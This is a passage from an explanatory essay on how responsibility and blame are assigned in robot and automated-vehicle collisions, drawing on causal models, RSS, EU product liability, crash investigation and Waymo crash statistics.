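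The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so a court couldn't use them directly to divide damages. They also fall as more people join in. If five people shove the robot and any one of them could have moved it alone, each has a degree of only 1/5, although none behaved any better than a single attacker. The formula measures how far each act was from being decisive, not how wrong it was.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the formula to check how well a system tolerates faults. A part with a degree of responsibility of 1 has no backup. If the robot has three separate brakes and any one can hold it, each brake has a degree of 1/3 for holding the robot, which stays in place even if two fail.

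The cyclist's decision to ride along the path also has a degree of 1, because without it there would have been no collision. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition that takes account of what is normal, because that affects what people call a cause. Riding on a cycle path is normal and shoving robots isn't, so most people would call the shove the cause.

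*AUDITA* (2026) instead adds a test of duty. A party that violated no duty is not culpable, however much the outcome depended on it, so the cyclist is cleared. The researchers tested the method on teams of AI agents solving school mathematics problems, into which they had deliberately introduced faults. The average error in assigning responsibility was 0.170 for the full method and 0.408 for a version that used causation alone. But agents that had violated no duty were also cleared in the answer key, so a method without that test was bound to do worse. The experiment doesn't show that clearing them was right.

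### Responsibility as the power to prevent a collision

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, treat events as a game in which the parties move in turn, sometimes without knowing what the others have done. They define three kinds of responsibility, each of which belongs to the smallest groups that meet a condition:

- **Forward responsibility:** before the game starts, the group has a strategy that is certain to prevent the outcome.
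- **Strategic backward responsibility:** at some point in what actually happened, the group could still have made sure of preventing the outcome, using only what it knew then.
- **Causal backward responsibility:** a different choice by the group would have prevented the outcome, given what everybody else did, even if the group could not have known this.

They then divide responsibility among individuals by the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. If the parties join a group one at a time, a party's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival gives the group the power to prevent the outcome. In the example, the passer-by could have prevented the collision by not shoving, and the robot by braking. Whoever joins first gives the group that power, so each has a share of 1/2 under all three definitions. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, these shares normally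 add up to 1.

What the robot knows can change how responsibility is shared. Suppose the shove sends the robot onto the path before its brakes can act, and a parked van blocks its view. It can stop in the near lane or drive on into the far lane, but it can't tell which lane the cyclist is in. It stops, and the cyclist hits it. The robot's causal share is 1/2, because driving on would have prevented the collision. Its forward and strategic shares are 0, because neither choice was certain to prevent a collision, and the passer-by has the whole share under both of those definitions.

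The two approaches disagree about an attacker who comes too late. Suppose one person shoves the robot away just before a second person would have done the same. In Chockler and Halpern's more detailed model of such cases, the second person isn't a cause and has a degree of responsibility of 0. Baier and colleagues hold both equally responsible. They compare such cases to two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment without knowing about each other, and argue that morality and the law would not assign responsibility based on whose bullet was faster.

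The definition gives an odd result when one attacker copies another. If either shove would have been enough to cause the collision, and the second person shoves only because the first did, the first could have prevented the collision by not shoving, but the second could not. The first therefore has the entire causal share and the second has none. Most people would probably blame the first more, but they would still blame the second.

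Later work applies these ideas to finding faults in programs. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) uses Shapley values to measure responsibility for reaching a bad state, and *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) extends the method to other requirements, including liveness. By treating the system's states as the players, an engineer can examine a failed run and find the states where a different next step would have prevented the failure. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adds chance and lets the parties weigh responsibility against reward. For example, a delivery company could accept slower service to reduce its share of responsibility for accidents.

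### One guilty party, several or none

Cheng and colleagues assumed that either the robot or the environment is responsible for each collision. Mitsch and colleagues examined this assumption in a two-page 2014 paper, *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*. Since no robot can be guaranteed never to collide, they argued that people usually want a norm under which everyone is safe if everyone complies.

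A norm based only on the moment of impact isn't enough to assign blame. Work that predates RSS compares two rear-end collisions. In one, a car cuts in front of another, which then hits it from behind. In the other, a driver falls asleep and hits the car in front. The collisions look identical at impact, but the front car is to blame in the first and behaved correctly in the second. This led to the conjecture that the model has to keep a record of certain earlier events, as RSS later did.

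Another possible rule bases blame on each party's position. It gives each robot a "domain of responsibility", such as the area its sensors cover. A robot is to blame if it hits something that was inside this area when it began its manoeuvre. If two robots drive towards each other and collide, both are to blame if each was inside the other's area. If each is outside the other's area and both suddenly turn, they may collide without either being to blame. Lanes and road signs help to avoid such gaps in responsibility.

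Mitsch and colleagues then assert, without proof, that if every possible collision had a unique guilty party, each robot's efforts to avoid guilt would make the whole system safe. A robot behaves correctly if it never causes a collision, even if it is involved in one. If all robots behaved correctly, the only collisions would be those that were unavoidable from the starting position.

The argument needs only the part of this condition that says every collision has at least one guilty party. If that is true and nobody is ever guilty, there are no collisions. The argument therefore still holds when both parties to a collision are guilty. It fails for the two robots that suddenly turn, because both can behave correctly and still collide. It must also be possible to follow all the rules at once, as it is in RSS.

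Assigning guilt to only one party may still help with incentives. Suppose two robots approach a doorway, either could prevent a collision by stopping, and both are guilty if neither does. Each might keep going and rely on the other to stop. If the rule makes only one of them guilty, that robot has to stop and the other can go through.

The party at fault may not be in the collision. In another of the paper's examples, a car cuts in front of a second car, which changes lanes to avoid it and hits a third. Like the passer-by who shoved the robot into the cyclist, the first driver caused the accident but did not collide with anyone. Under RSS, which is applied to cars in pairs, the second driver would be responsible for moving dangerously close to the third. Mitsch and colleagues also leave open how to prevent collisions that several robots cause together when none of them can detect that it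 is contributing.

The paper notes that even perfect rules about guilt wouldn't ensure that robots reach their destinations. If one robot's goal is to stay in a place forever and another's is to reach it, they can't both succeed. The paper suggests agreements about space and time, such as letting each robot enter another's area for a limited period.

### Sharing the work of avoiding a collision

Robot designers also use "responsibility" to mean the share of the effort each party should make to avoid a collision, before anything has gone wrong. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) describes a popular method, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, which originally split this responsibility equally. The method calculates the smallest change in the parties' relative velocity that would prevent a collision, and each party makes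 half of it.

Suppose the delivery robot and the cyclist are heading towards each other and will meet in four seconds. Their centres would pass 0.4 metres apart but need to be 1.2 metres apart. To gain the missing 0.8 metres, each should move sideways at 0.1 metres per second, in opposite directions. If the cyclist doesn't move, the robot's first correction provides only half of what is needed. The robot can correct its path again, but with less time left. If somebody has just shoved the robot, it may not be able to provide even its own half.

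An equal split also ignores people's customs, such as drivers expecting the car behind to do more to avoid a collision than the car in front. Cosner, Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the shares from recordings of Boston traffic (*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, 2023). They use a control barrier function h, which measures the remaining safety margin, and require that h never shrink faster than α·h for some constant α, so the margin can approach zero but never become negative.

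In a simplified case, h is the distance beyond the required minimum, and each party controls its speed directly. When h is 4 metres and α is 0.5 per second, the gap may close at no more than 2 metres per second. An equal split allows each party to contribute 1 metre per second. The network can shift these limits by γ, for example to 0.5 for the party with more responsibility and 1.5 for the other. The γ values must add up to at least zero, so the gap never closes too fast if both parties keep to their limits.

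Cosner and colleagues compared the learned shares with an equal split and with a worst-case rule, which requires a car to stay safe whatever others do. They simulated 120 ten-second scenarios with each.

| | Worst case | Equal split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving that broke the rule | 44% | 8.1% | 9.5% |
| Safety violations in simulation | 0.83% | 2.5% | 0.83% |
| Distance covered (their measure) | 290 | 309 | 308 |

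The learned shares matched the worst-case rule on safety and made nearly as much progress as the equal split. But the safety figures amount to one scenario in 120 and three in 120, so their safety advantage over the equal split is very uncertain.

Cosner and colleagues also used the shares to analyse two crashes. In the first, one car rear-ended another at a junction, and they interpreted the results to mean that the rear driver was responsible. In the second, a driver turned onto a road in front of an approaching car, which kept accelerating. The turning driver had the larger share at first, but they concluded that the accelerating driver was ultimately culpable because that car violated its limit by more just before the crash. They acknowledge that this analysis is subjective and only one of many possible interpretations.

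Recordings show what people did but not why. A driver who slows down may be making room or may just want to drive slowly. Remy and colleagues define responsibility as the willingness to depart from what one would otherwise do, so they have to assume what each driver wanted. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) extends the method to several possible divisions of responsibility in the same situation. Remy, Chang and Leung used five minutes of traffic at one junction and assumed that every driver wanted to travel at 10 metres per second.

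Nobody can observe the true shares, so the test was how well they predicted where cars would go over the next second. The average error was about 0.2 metres, compared with 0.41 if every driver simply did what the model assumed they wanted. A similar network that predicted the movements directly, without any shares, was more accurate, with an error of 0.14 metres, though the shares may make the predictions easier to interpret.

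Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that the shares of responsibility were fair. If cyclists always give way to aggressive drivers, the method will assign cyclists most of the responsibility. The method is also poorly suited to deliberate attacks, because an attacker isn't trying to keep any distance.

### What the robot chose and what the person meant

A robot can choose correctly and still be part of a collision, so Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify a robot's choices separately from their results. A program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans makes the high-level decisions, while other software handles sensing and movement. A verifier examines the choices the program could make in response to any information the sensors might give it.

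One requirement for the delivery robot could be that it never chooses to drive onto the path when it believes a cyclist is near. The shove doesn't violate this, because the robot didn't choose to move. A second requirement could be that it chooses to lock the brakes whenever it believes it is waiting. If the fault was in the decision program, the verifier would find it. But the proof would still be correct if the program gave the right command and the brake software didn't carry it out, even though the robot would roll into the cyclist.

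Mistaken beliefs don't invalidate such a proof either. A robot with a dirty camera may believe that the path is empty and drive into somebody without choosing an action it believed was dangerous. As with the farm robot, the designer has to test the sensors separately.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes into account what a person believed before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. Suppose the passer-by thought there was a 50% chance that the brakes would hold and, without looking, a 40% chance that a cyclist was close enough to get hit. The shove is a cause of a collision only if the brakes are off and a cyclist is coming, so the degree of blame is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

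A lawyer could argue that the passer-by should have looked. The passer-by would then have seen the cyclist, so by this standard their degree of blame is 0.5. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor has no blame relative to what they knew, but a lot relative to what they should have known.

These definitions deliberately leave out intention. A passer-by who hopes to injure the cyclist and one who is only showing off have the same degree of blame if they believe the same things about the brakes and the traffic. Baier and colleagues also leave out intention, and so avoid the word "blameworthiness".

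Most people care a great deal about intention. Somebody who stumbles against a robot may owe an apology, whereas somebody who uses it as a weapon against a cyclist has probably committed a crime and might do it again. Intention matters less for deciding what the robot must withstand, since a stumble and a shove can be the same movement. But it helps predict what happens next, because an attacker may follow a robot that backs away, while a person who stumbled won't.

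### Who has to pay

A court deciding who must compensate the cyclist considers both who caused the harm and who broke a rule. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) explains that a negligence claim usually requires harm, a duty of care towards the victim, a breach of that duty, and a close enough causal link between the breach and the harm. A claim against the passer-by meets all four conditions, and a deliberate push may also be a separate legal wrong. The cyclist's choice of route helped to cause the accident but breached no duty.

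A robot can't be negligent, because carelessness is a state of mind. Claims about faulty technology usually rely on product liability, which requires a defect rather than a careless act. Sartor and colleagues argue that people can reasonably expect a machine that replaces a human to be at least as safe as a careful human doing the same job. A human courier who left a trolley beside a cycle path without putting the brake on would be careless, so a robot that did the same would fall short of this standard, and its maker may be liable.

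Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss in proportion to each party's fault. Suppose the cyclist was looking at a phone, the damage is €10,000, and the court assigns 60% of the fault to the passer-by, 30% to the maker and 10% to the cyclist. The cyclist then receives €9,000. Under contributory negligence, an older rule in English and American law, the cyclist would have received nothing.

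Courts softened that rule with the doctrine of last clear chance, which let careless victims recover their loss if the other party had the last clear opportunity to avoid the accident. RSS similarly requires drivers to avoid a collision that somebody else is causing, but it makes a driver who fails to do so responsible alongside the other driver. Last clear chance put the whole loss on the party who had the last opportunity.

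### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. The victim doesn't have to show the maker was careless.

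The directive doesn't reduce a maker's liability when a third party helped to cause the damage. If the delivery robot was defective because its brakes were off, the cyclist can claim the full €9,000 from the maker, even though the passer-by was mostly at fault. The maker may be able to recover some of it from the passer-by under national law, if the passer-by can be found. The victim's own fault can still reduce the payment, as it does here.

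This is very different from Cheng and colleagues' proposal. Even if a verifier correctly reported that the passer-by broke a rule, the maker might still have to pay for everything except the cyclist's own share. But if the brakes were on and the passer-by tipped the robot over with a crowbar, the maker would owe nothing under the directive unless the robot had another defect.

The cyclist normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This could be hard without access to the robot's software, so a court must presume a defect in some cases, such as when the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence or the robot does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such an injury. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the cyclist may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of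 these presumptions.

A court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. According to the directive's introductory text, published by the Council of the European Union, reasonably foreseeable use includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour. Shoving somebody else's robot may be predictable but is unlikely to be lawful, so the maker could argue that this presumption doesn't apply. The cyclist could reply that being parked without brakes beside a cycle path is an obvious malfunction, whoever sets the robot moving.

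Makers can generally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defence doesn't work if software under their control caused the defect, or if they failed to supply an update needed for safety. The maker of the delivery robot therefore can't avoid liability just because last week's update introduced the brake fault.

### The records an investigator needs

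To decide any of this, an investigator has to know what the robot did before the collision. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, propose that every robot carry an "ethical black box", similar to the flight recorder on an aircraft. It would record, with the time of each entry:

- what the sensors registered, including samples of camera images and sound;
- the commands to the motors and the actual positions of the joints;
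- speech and anything shown on a screen;
- battery level, network connection and the robot's location;
- the high-level decisions of its software.

If the delivery robot's accelerometer recorded a sudden jolt without a command to the motors, that would suggest somebody had pushed it. The record would also need to include both the command to lock the brakes and their actual state, so that an investigator could tell whether the decision program failed to send the command or the brakes failed to respond. The camera might show whether the passer-by looked at the cyclist before pushing the robot, which is evidence about intention that no model of the robot contains.

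To assign fault under a model such as RSS, the investigator also has to know the software version and which limits were in force, such as the assumed top speed of people nearby. In Sartor and colleagues' simulation of traffic at junctions, monitors record possible violations and the vehicles can log the reasoning behind their actions. Another component then decides whether a violation is punishable or falls under an exception.

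Winfield and colleagues propose analysing such records with why-because analysis. Investigators list the relevant events, including things that should have happened but didn't, and link them in a graph. They test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one.

In their example, a fictional elderly woman named Rose falls while reaching for a high cupboard, and her care robot fails to call for help. The investigators treat these as two accidents and conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall but did fail in one of its main duties afterwards. A cleaner's disinfectant had damaged its sensors, and it had lost its connection to the equipment in Rose's home. The robot needed both working sensors and the connection to raise the alarm, so either fault alone would have prevented it. If one considers only these two faults, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives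 each a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the missing alarm.

Such an investigation is meant to prevent further accidents, and Winfield and colleagues point out that safety-critical industries usually keep it separate from blame and liability. In aviation, rules may prevent anyone from using the information to punish staff or sue a company, so that people can speak openly. The European directive, by contrast, requires a maker to disclose relevant evidence to a claimant with a plausible case. An engineer who expects the cyclist's lawyer to read the investigation report might be less willing to admit that a brake test was skipped.

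A maker can't avoid this problem by recording nothing. The directive's introductory text says that a court should presume a product defective if the law requires it to log its operation and it has no means of doing so. But recorders have limited storage and overwrite their oldest data. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours, and those in cars may keep as little as 30 seconds. The cyclist has three years to bring a claim, so somebody has to copy the robot's data soon after the accident.

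## Whether robots that are never at fault prevent harm

The main objection to defining safety by responsibility is that a robot that is never at fault is not necessarily safe. The purpose of safety is to prevent injury, and a robot can be involved in many collisions that injure people without being at fault. If a cyclist breaks a wrist in one of these collisions, the injury is just as painful no matter who has to pay for it.

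The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, imagines a robotaxi that brakes more suddenly than human drivers expect, so cars behind it keep hitting it. None of these crashes is its fault, but it has twice as many crashes as a human driver. Under the basic rules of RSS, this robotaxi would not be to blame as long as it braked no harder than those rules allow.

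The example is possible but extreme. Suppose human drivers average four crashes per million miles, always between two cars and always with one driver at fault. The average driver then causes two crashes and is the innocent party in two. If other drivers hit a faultless robotaxi as often as they hit anyone else, it would have two crashes. It would have to get hit twice as often as a human driver to match the human total of four, and four times as often to have eight.

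### What a robot can do about other people's mistakes

A defender of responsibility-based safety can reply that no robot controls what others do, and that nobody would get hurt if everyone followed the rules.

A robot can often avoid the results of mistakes by people it can't control, but a count of its at-fault crashes doesn't measure how well it does this. The robotaxi company Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, but they suggest that the party who wasn't at fault could have prevented most of the crashes.

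The duty to evade in RSS partly answers the objection, but it begins only once the other driver has broken a rule, and a careful driver often holds back earlier.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a robotaxi that turned across the path of a speeding car at night. The robotaxi predicted that the car would turn, as its lane markings required. When the car came straight on, the robotaxi made an emergency stop in front of it, and they collided. The company said that the other driver was more at fault. Yet the robotaxi could have let the car pass first, and stopping there was probably a bad idea. If the robotaxi was at a standstill when they collided, it would bear no responsibility under passive safety.

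The other half of the reply is a correct theorem about RSS, but human drivers don't all follow the rules. Koopman doubts that crashes would disappear even if every vehicle were a robotaxi. Some crashes might be nobody's fault, and software that learns from experience might get better at avoiding blame without reducing harm. How well the theorem would protect people on real roads depends on whether the model's assumptions about brakes and road surfaces are correct.

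### Icy roads and worn brakes

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, tested the RSS following distance against such variations. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, funded the work. The table gives some of their results for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. Braking is in g (about 9.8 metres per second squared), and each distance covers the worst case within its range.

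| Braking available to the rear car | Front car brakes at 0.7–1 g | Front car may brake harder than 1 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05–0.1 g (ice) | 695 m | 727 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.6–1 g | 41 m | 72 m |
| More than 1 g | 17 m | 49 m |

The longest distance is the sum of the 13 metres the rear car covers before it responds and the 714 metres it then needs to stop at 0.05 g. In the last column, the front car's braking has no upper limit, so the calculation allows for that car stopping instantly.

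A car that used one distance for all conditions would have to stay 727 metres behind the next car even on a dry summer day. If it used a shorter distance, the proof would not cover some conditions. The car may also be unable to determine which row applies. Its brakes may be wet, worn or overheated, and the car in front may have better tyres than usual. In snow, the front car's wheels may be in a cleared track while the rear car's wheels, slightly to one side, are on ice.

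Assuming that the road has poor grip isn't enough to ensure safety. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) points out that the dangerous mistake about the front car is to underestimate its grip, because the rear car then expects it to take longer to stop. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 metres per second, if the rear car assumed that the front car could brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared instead of 8, it would follow at 25 metres instead of 40.

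Conditions may also change while a car is braking. Koopman and colleagues describe a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other. The rear car, which had left a large gap, then hits the ice and slides to the bottom, where the front car slides back into it. Both cars could be responsible under RSS, although by then neither could prevent the collision.

The paper also comes closest to an answer from the defenders of RSS, since one of its authors, Weast, worked at Intel. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as "flat, dry motorway" and "hill with patches of ice", each with its own braking limits and its own proof. The car switches to a more cautious set when, for example, it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather or a ball rolls into the street and a child may follow.

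The proofs stay exact, and engineers can test the worst case in each set on a track. The uncertainty is now about whether the car has chosen the right set. If it mistakes ice for a dry road, it may follow at 41 metres when it needs nearly 700. Koopman and colleagues don't measure how often a car would make this mistake. Hasuo lists later work that tries to build perception errors into RSS itself.

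### Safety as a list of constraints

Koopman and Widen (2024) conclude in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the definition of safety needs to change. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and considers only harm from malfunctions. This approach assumes that a vehicle will be safe if it works as its designers intended.

Robotaxis in San Francisco gave reason to doubt that robots prevent harm just by never being at fault. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, often because the vehicle had stopped when it couldn't handle a situation safely. A robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine satisfies passive safety and may hit nobody, but people in a burning building have to wait longer for help.

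In the proposed definitions, a system is acceptably safe if it meets all its safety constraints and its makers can show this with a structured argument backed by evidence. The constraints come from everyone the system might affect. One could limit total risk, and another could require robotaxis to clear the lane whenever a fire engine with its lights on is near. A loss is any adverse outcome, including harm to society, and "allocation of blame does not affect whether a loss occurred".

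Fault still matters, as one constraint among several. Koopman and Widen want a vehicle's software to drive at least as carefully as a reasonable person would. In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, they propose treating the software as a "computer driver", which a court could find negligent if it was less careful than an attentive, unimpaired human. They would hold the manufacturer responsible.

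A company can't excuse a car that runs a red light and kills somebody by showing that its fleet saves lives overall, just as a surgeon who has saved a thousand patients may not kill one through carelessness. It also can't excuse a high number of crashes by showing that other drivers were at fault. Koopman and Widen would require robotaxis to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes. A crash would count as at-fault unless the company's share of the fault was negligible, perhaps a few percent.

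A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 illustrates the difference. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her, then pulled over with her underneath. A verdict based on who started the collision would blame the human driver and clear the robotaxi of its first impact with her. In slides on negligent driving, Koopman (2024) argues that the robotaxi should have been more cautious even before the other car hit her, because it had accelerated towards her in a crosswalk when that collision was readily predictable.

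The proposal has drawbacks. Passive safety fits into one formula that a theorem prover can check, but nobody can write and check such a formula for an open list of constraints from fire departments, regulators and cyclists. Some constraints could also increase total deaths. Koopman and Widen consider a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and expect some people to find it unacceptable. Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year, 20 of them pedestrians. With the technology, it would have 50, 40 of them pedestrians. If the city rejected it, 20 fewer pedestrians would die each year, but 70 more other people would. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints may reduce the total benefit, but they don't say how much reduction would be too much.

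### Counting all crashes

Waymo's records can be used to compare all of a robotaxi fleet's crashes with those that were its fault. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77. The human rate comes from police reports in the same areas. Waymo raised it to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes not reported to police, and adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

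| Injury crashes over the same distance | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end collisions account for about a sixth of the crashes expected of human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. Koopman's imaginary robotaxi would do badly in these collisions, so it matters whether Waymo's cars were in front or behind.

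*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation independent of Waymo. They used the reports that companies must file with the American road safety regulator. Because these include scrapes that most people would never report, they counted only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

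In crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% lower than for human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for cars driven by humans. With so few crashes, the true difference in how often Waymo's cars are hit from behind could be anything from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. Even a 3% increase would be far below the fourfold increase required in Koopman's example. Waymo's cars were therefore at fault less often without being hit from behind noticeably more often.

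Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor to 5 of the 64 crashes and perhaps to another 5. Waymo's cars therefore had at most 0.2 at-fault crashes per million miles, compared with 1.28 crashes of all kinds. Counting all crashes, they had 68% fewer than human drivers. If human drivers are the main contributor to half of their crashes, Waymo's cars had at least 90% fewer at-fault crashes, so a company that published only the at-fault figure would look considerably safer.

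### Counting insurance claims

Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault in its crashes, because it considers fault a legal question. It refers instead to studies with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which count liability claims. Other people make these claims for damage or injury that they blame on the insured vehicle, so counting them is closer to counting at-fault crashes.

The first study covered 3.8 million miles driven by Waymo cars. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that the study compared Waymo's claims with more than 600,000 claims against human drivers, matched by postcode area. Waymo had 76% fewer property claims per mile and no injury claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the property claim rates as 0.78 per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers, but notes that Swiss Re had to estimate how far the insured people drove.

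The second study, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles*, covered 25.3 million miles. According to the figures quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*, Waymo had 9 property claims where human drivers would have had 78, an 88% reduction, and 2 injury claims where they would have had 26, a 92% reduction. Both injury claims were still open. Compared with human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims (Waymo, 2024).

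In a statement that Insurance-Canada.ca reprinted, Waymo said the study gave robust evidence that the company had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. The low number of claims suggests this. But Koopman points out that an insurance or court decision may take years, that companies can settle without admitting fault, and that an injured pedestrian may not find a lawyer if little money is at stake. These problems affect claims against human drivers too, though a robotaxi company has more money for lawyers and holds the recordings of the crash.

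### What the counts leave out

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| All injury crashes per mile | Who caused them, and harm that the car caused without touching anyone |
| At-fault crashes or liability claims | Crashes that the car provoked or could have prevented |
| Which vehicle struck the other | Why they collided, for example because one cut in |

Even a count of all crashes can miss harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that drove onto a freeway by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, a driver swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's 82% figure excludes this crash because the comparison covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touches a Waymo. The Waymo was also not at fault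 by the motion planners' definition, because it was stationary and touched nothing.

The article sorts 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. At least one of these looks deliberate. An SUV cut in front of a Waymo, backed into it, pulled forward and backed into it again.

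When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, they had usually stopped in the wrong place or for too long. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but rolled onto his foot. The car again counted as not at fault once it had stopped, but it stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted it off.

Classifying collisions by who struck whom doesn't distinguish an attacker from a victim. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the only collision in which a Waymo hit the car ahead was simulated. The other driver had cut in and braked immediately, apparently out of hostility. Under RSS, the other driver would probably be at fault, but this method counts the collision against Waymo.

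*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares rear-end crashes across all companies that report to the regulator. Among the more serious crashes, the ratio of times an automated car struck another vehicle to times it was struck was about 0.12. For human drivers this ratio is 1. The method assumes that cars get struck in proportion to how much they drive. If automated cars get struck more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are.

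Jang finds no sign of this, because automated cars were stationary 52% of the time when another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with 65% for human drivers. This isn't very reassuring, since a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when it is hit. For Waymo, Teoh and colleagues' rates per mile are better evidence because they don't depend on the assumption.

Both studies depend on reports written by the companies. Jang used a language model to identify from the reports which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang therefore used the points of contact for the main result. Teoh and colleagues read the reports themselves, so the companies' wording may have influenced their judgments too.

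Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, the Waymo was empty. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure somebody. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82% lower than that of human drivers.

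The size of the estimated reduction in injury crashes also depends on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use police-reported crashes from the whole urban area. Waymo has fewer injury crashes under either baseline, but the reduction is 90% with its own and 76% with theirs.

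There is still too little evidence to draw a conclusion about deaths. Koopman divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash, regardless of fault, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths at roughly 100 million miles. Koopman compares this with 0.63 for human drivers, but that is the probability of at least one fatal crash in that distance, and the expected number is about one. Waymo's figure is lower, but one more death would reverse the comparison.

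None of this shows that other robots would do as well. Waymo's cars had fewer crashes of almost every kind, so their record doesn't show what happens when a company reduces only its at-fault crashes. Most other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage.

### How people assign blame

Formal verdicts don't always match the judgements of ordinary people. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car controlled by both a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the machine less.

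The first result agrees with RSS. The second doesn't, because RSS has no discount for machines.

De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability*, studied how people judge crashes that were somebody else's fault. Participants held the maker of a self-driving car that was not at fault more liable than a human driver in the same position. They paid more attention to the self-driving car and more readily imagined what it could have done to avoid the crash.

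RSS applies much the same test when it checks whether a car had a legal evasive manoeuvre, but it applies it to humans and machines alike. So a company whose car is never at fault under RSS might still lose a jury trial. The experiments can't show how often that would happen, because people who read about an imaginary crash don't hear evidence and arguments as jurors do.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

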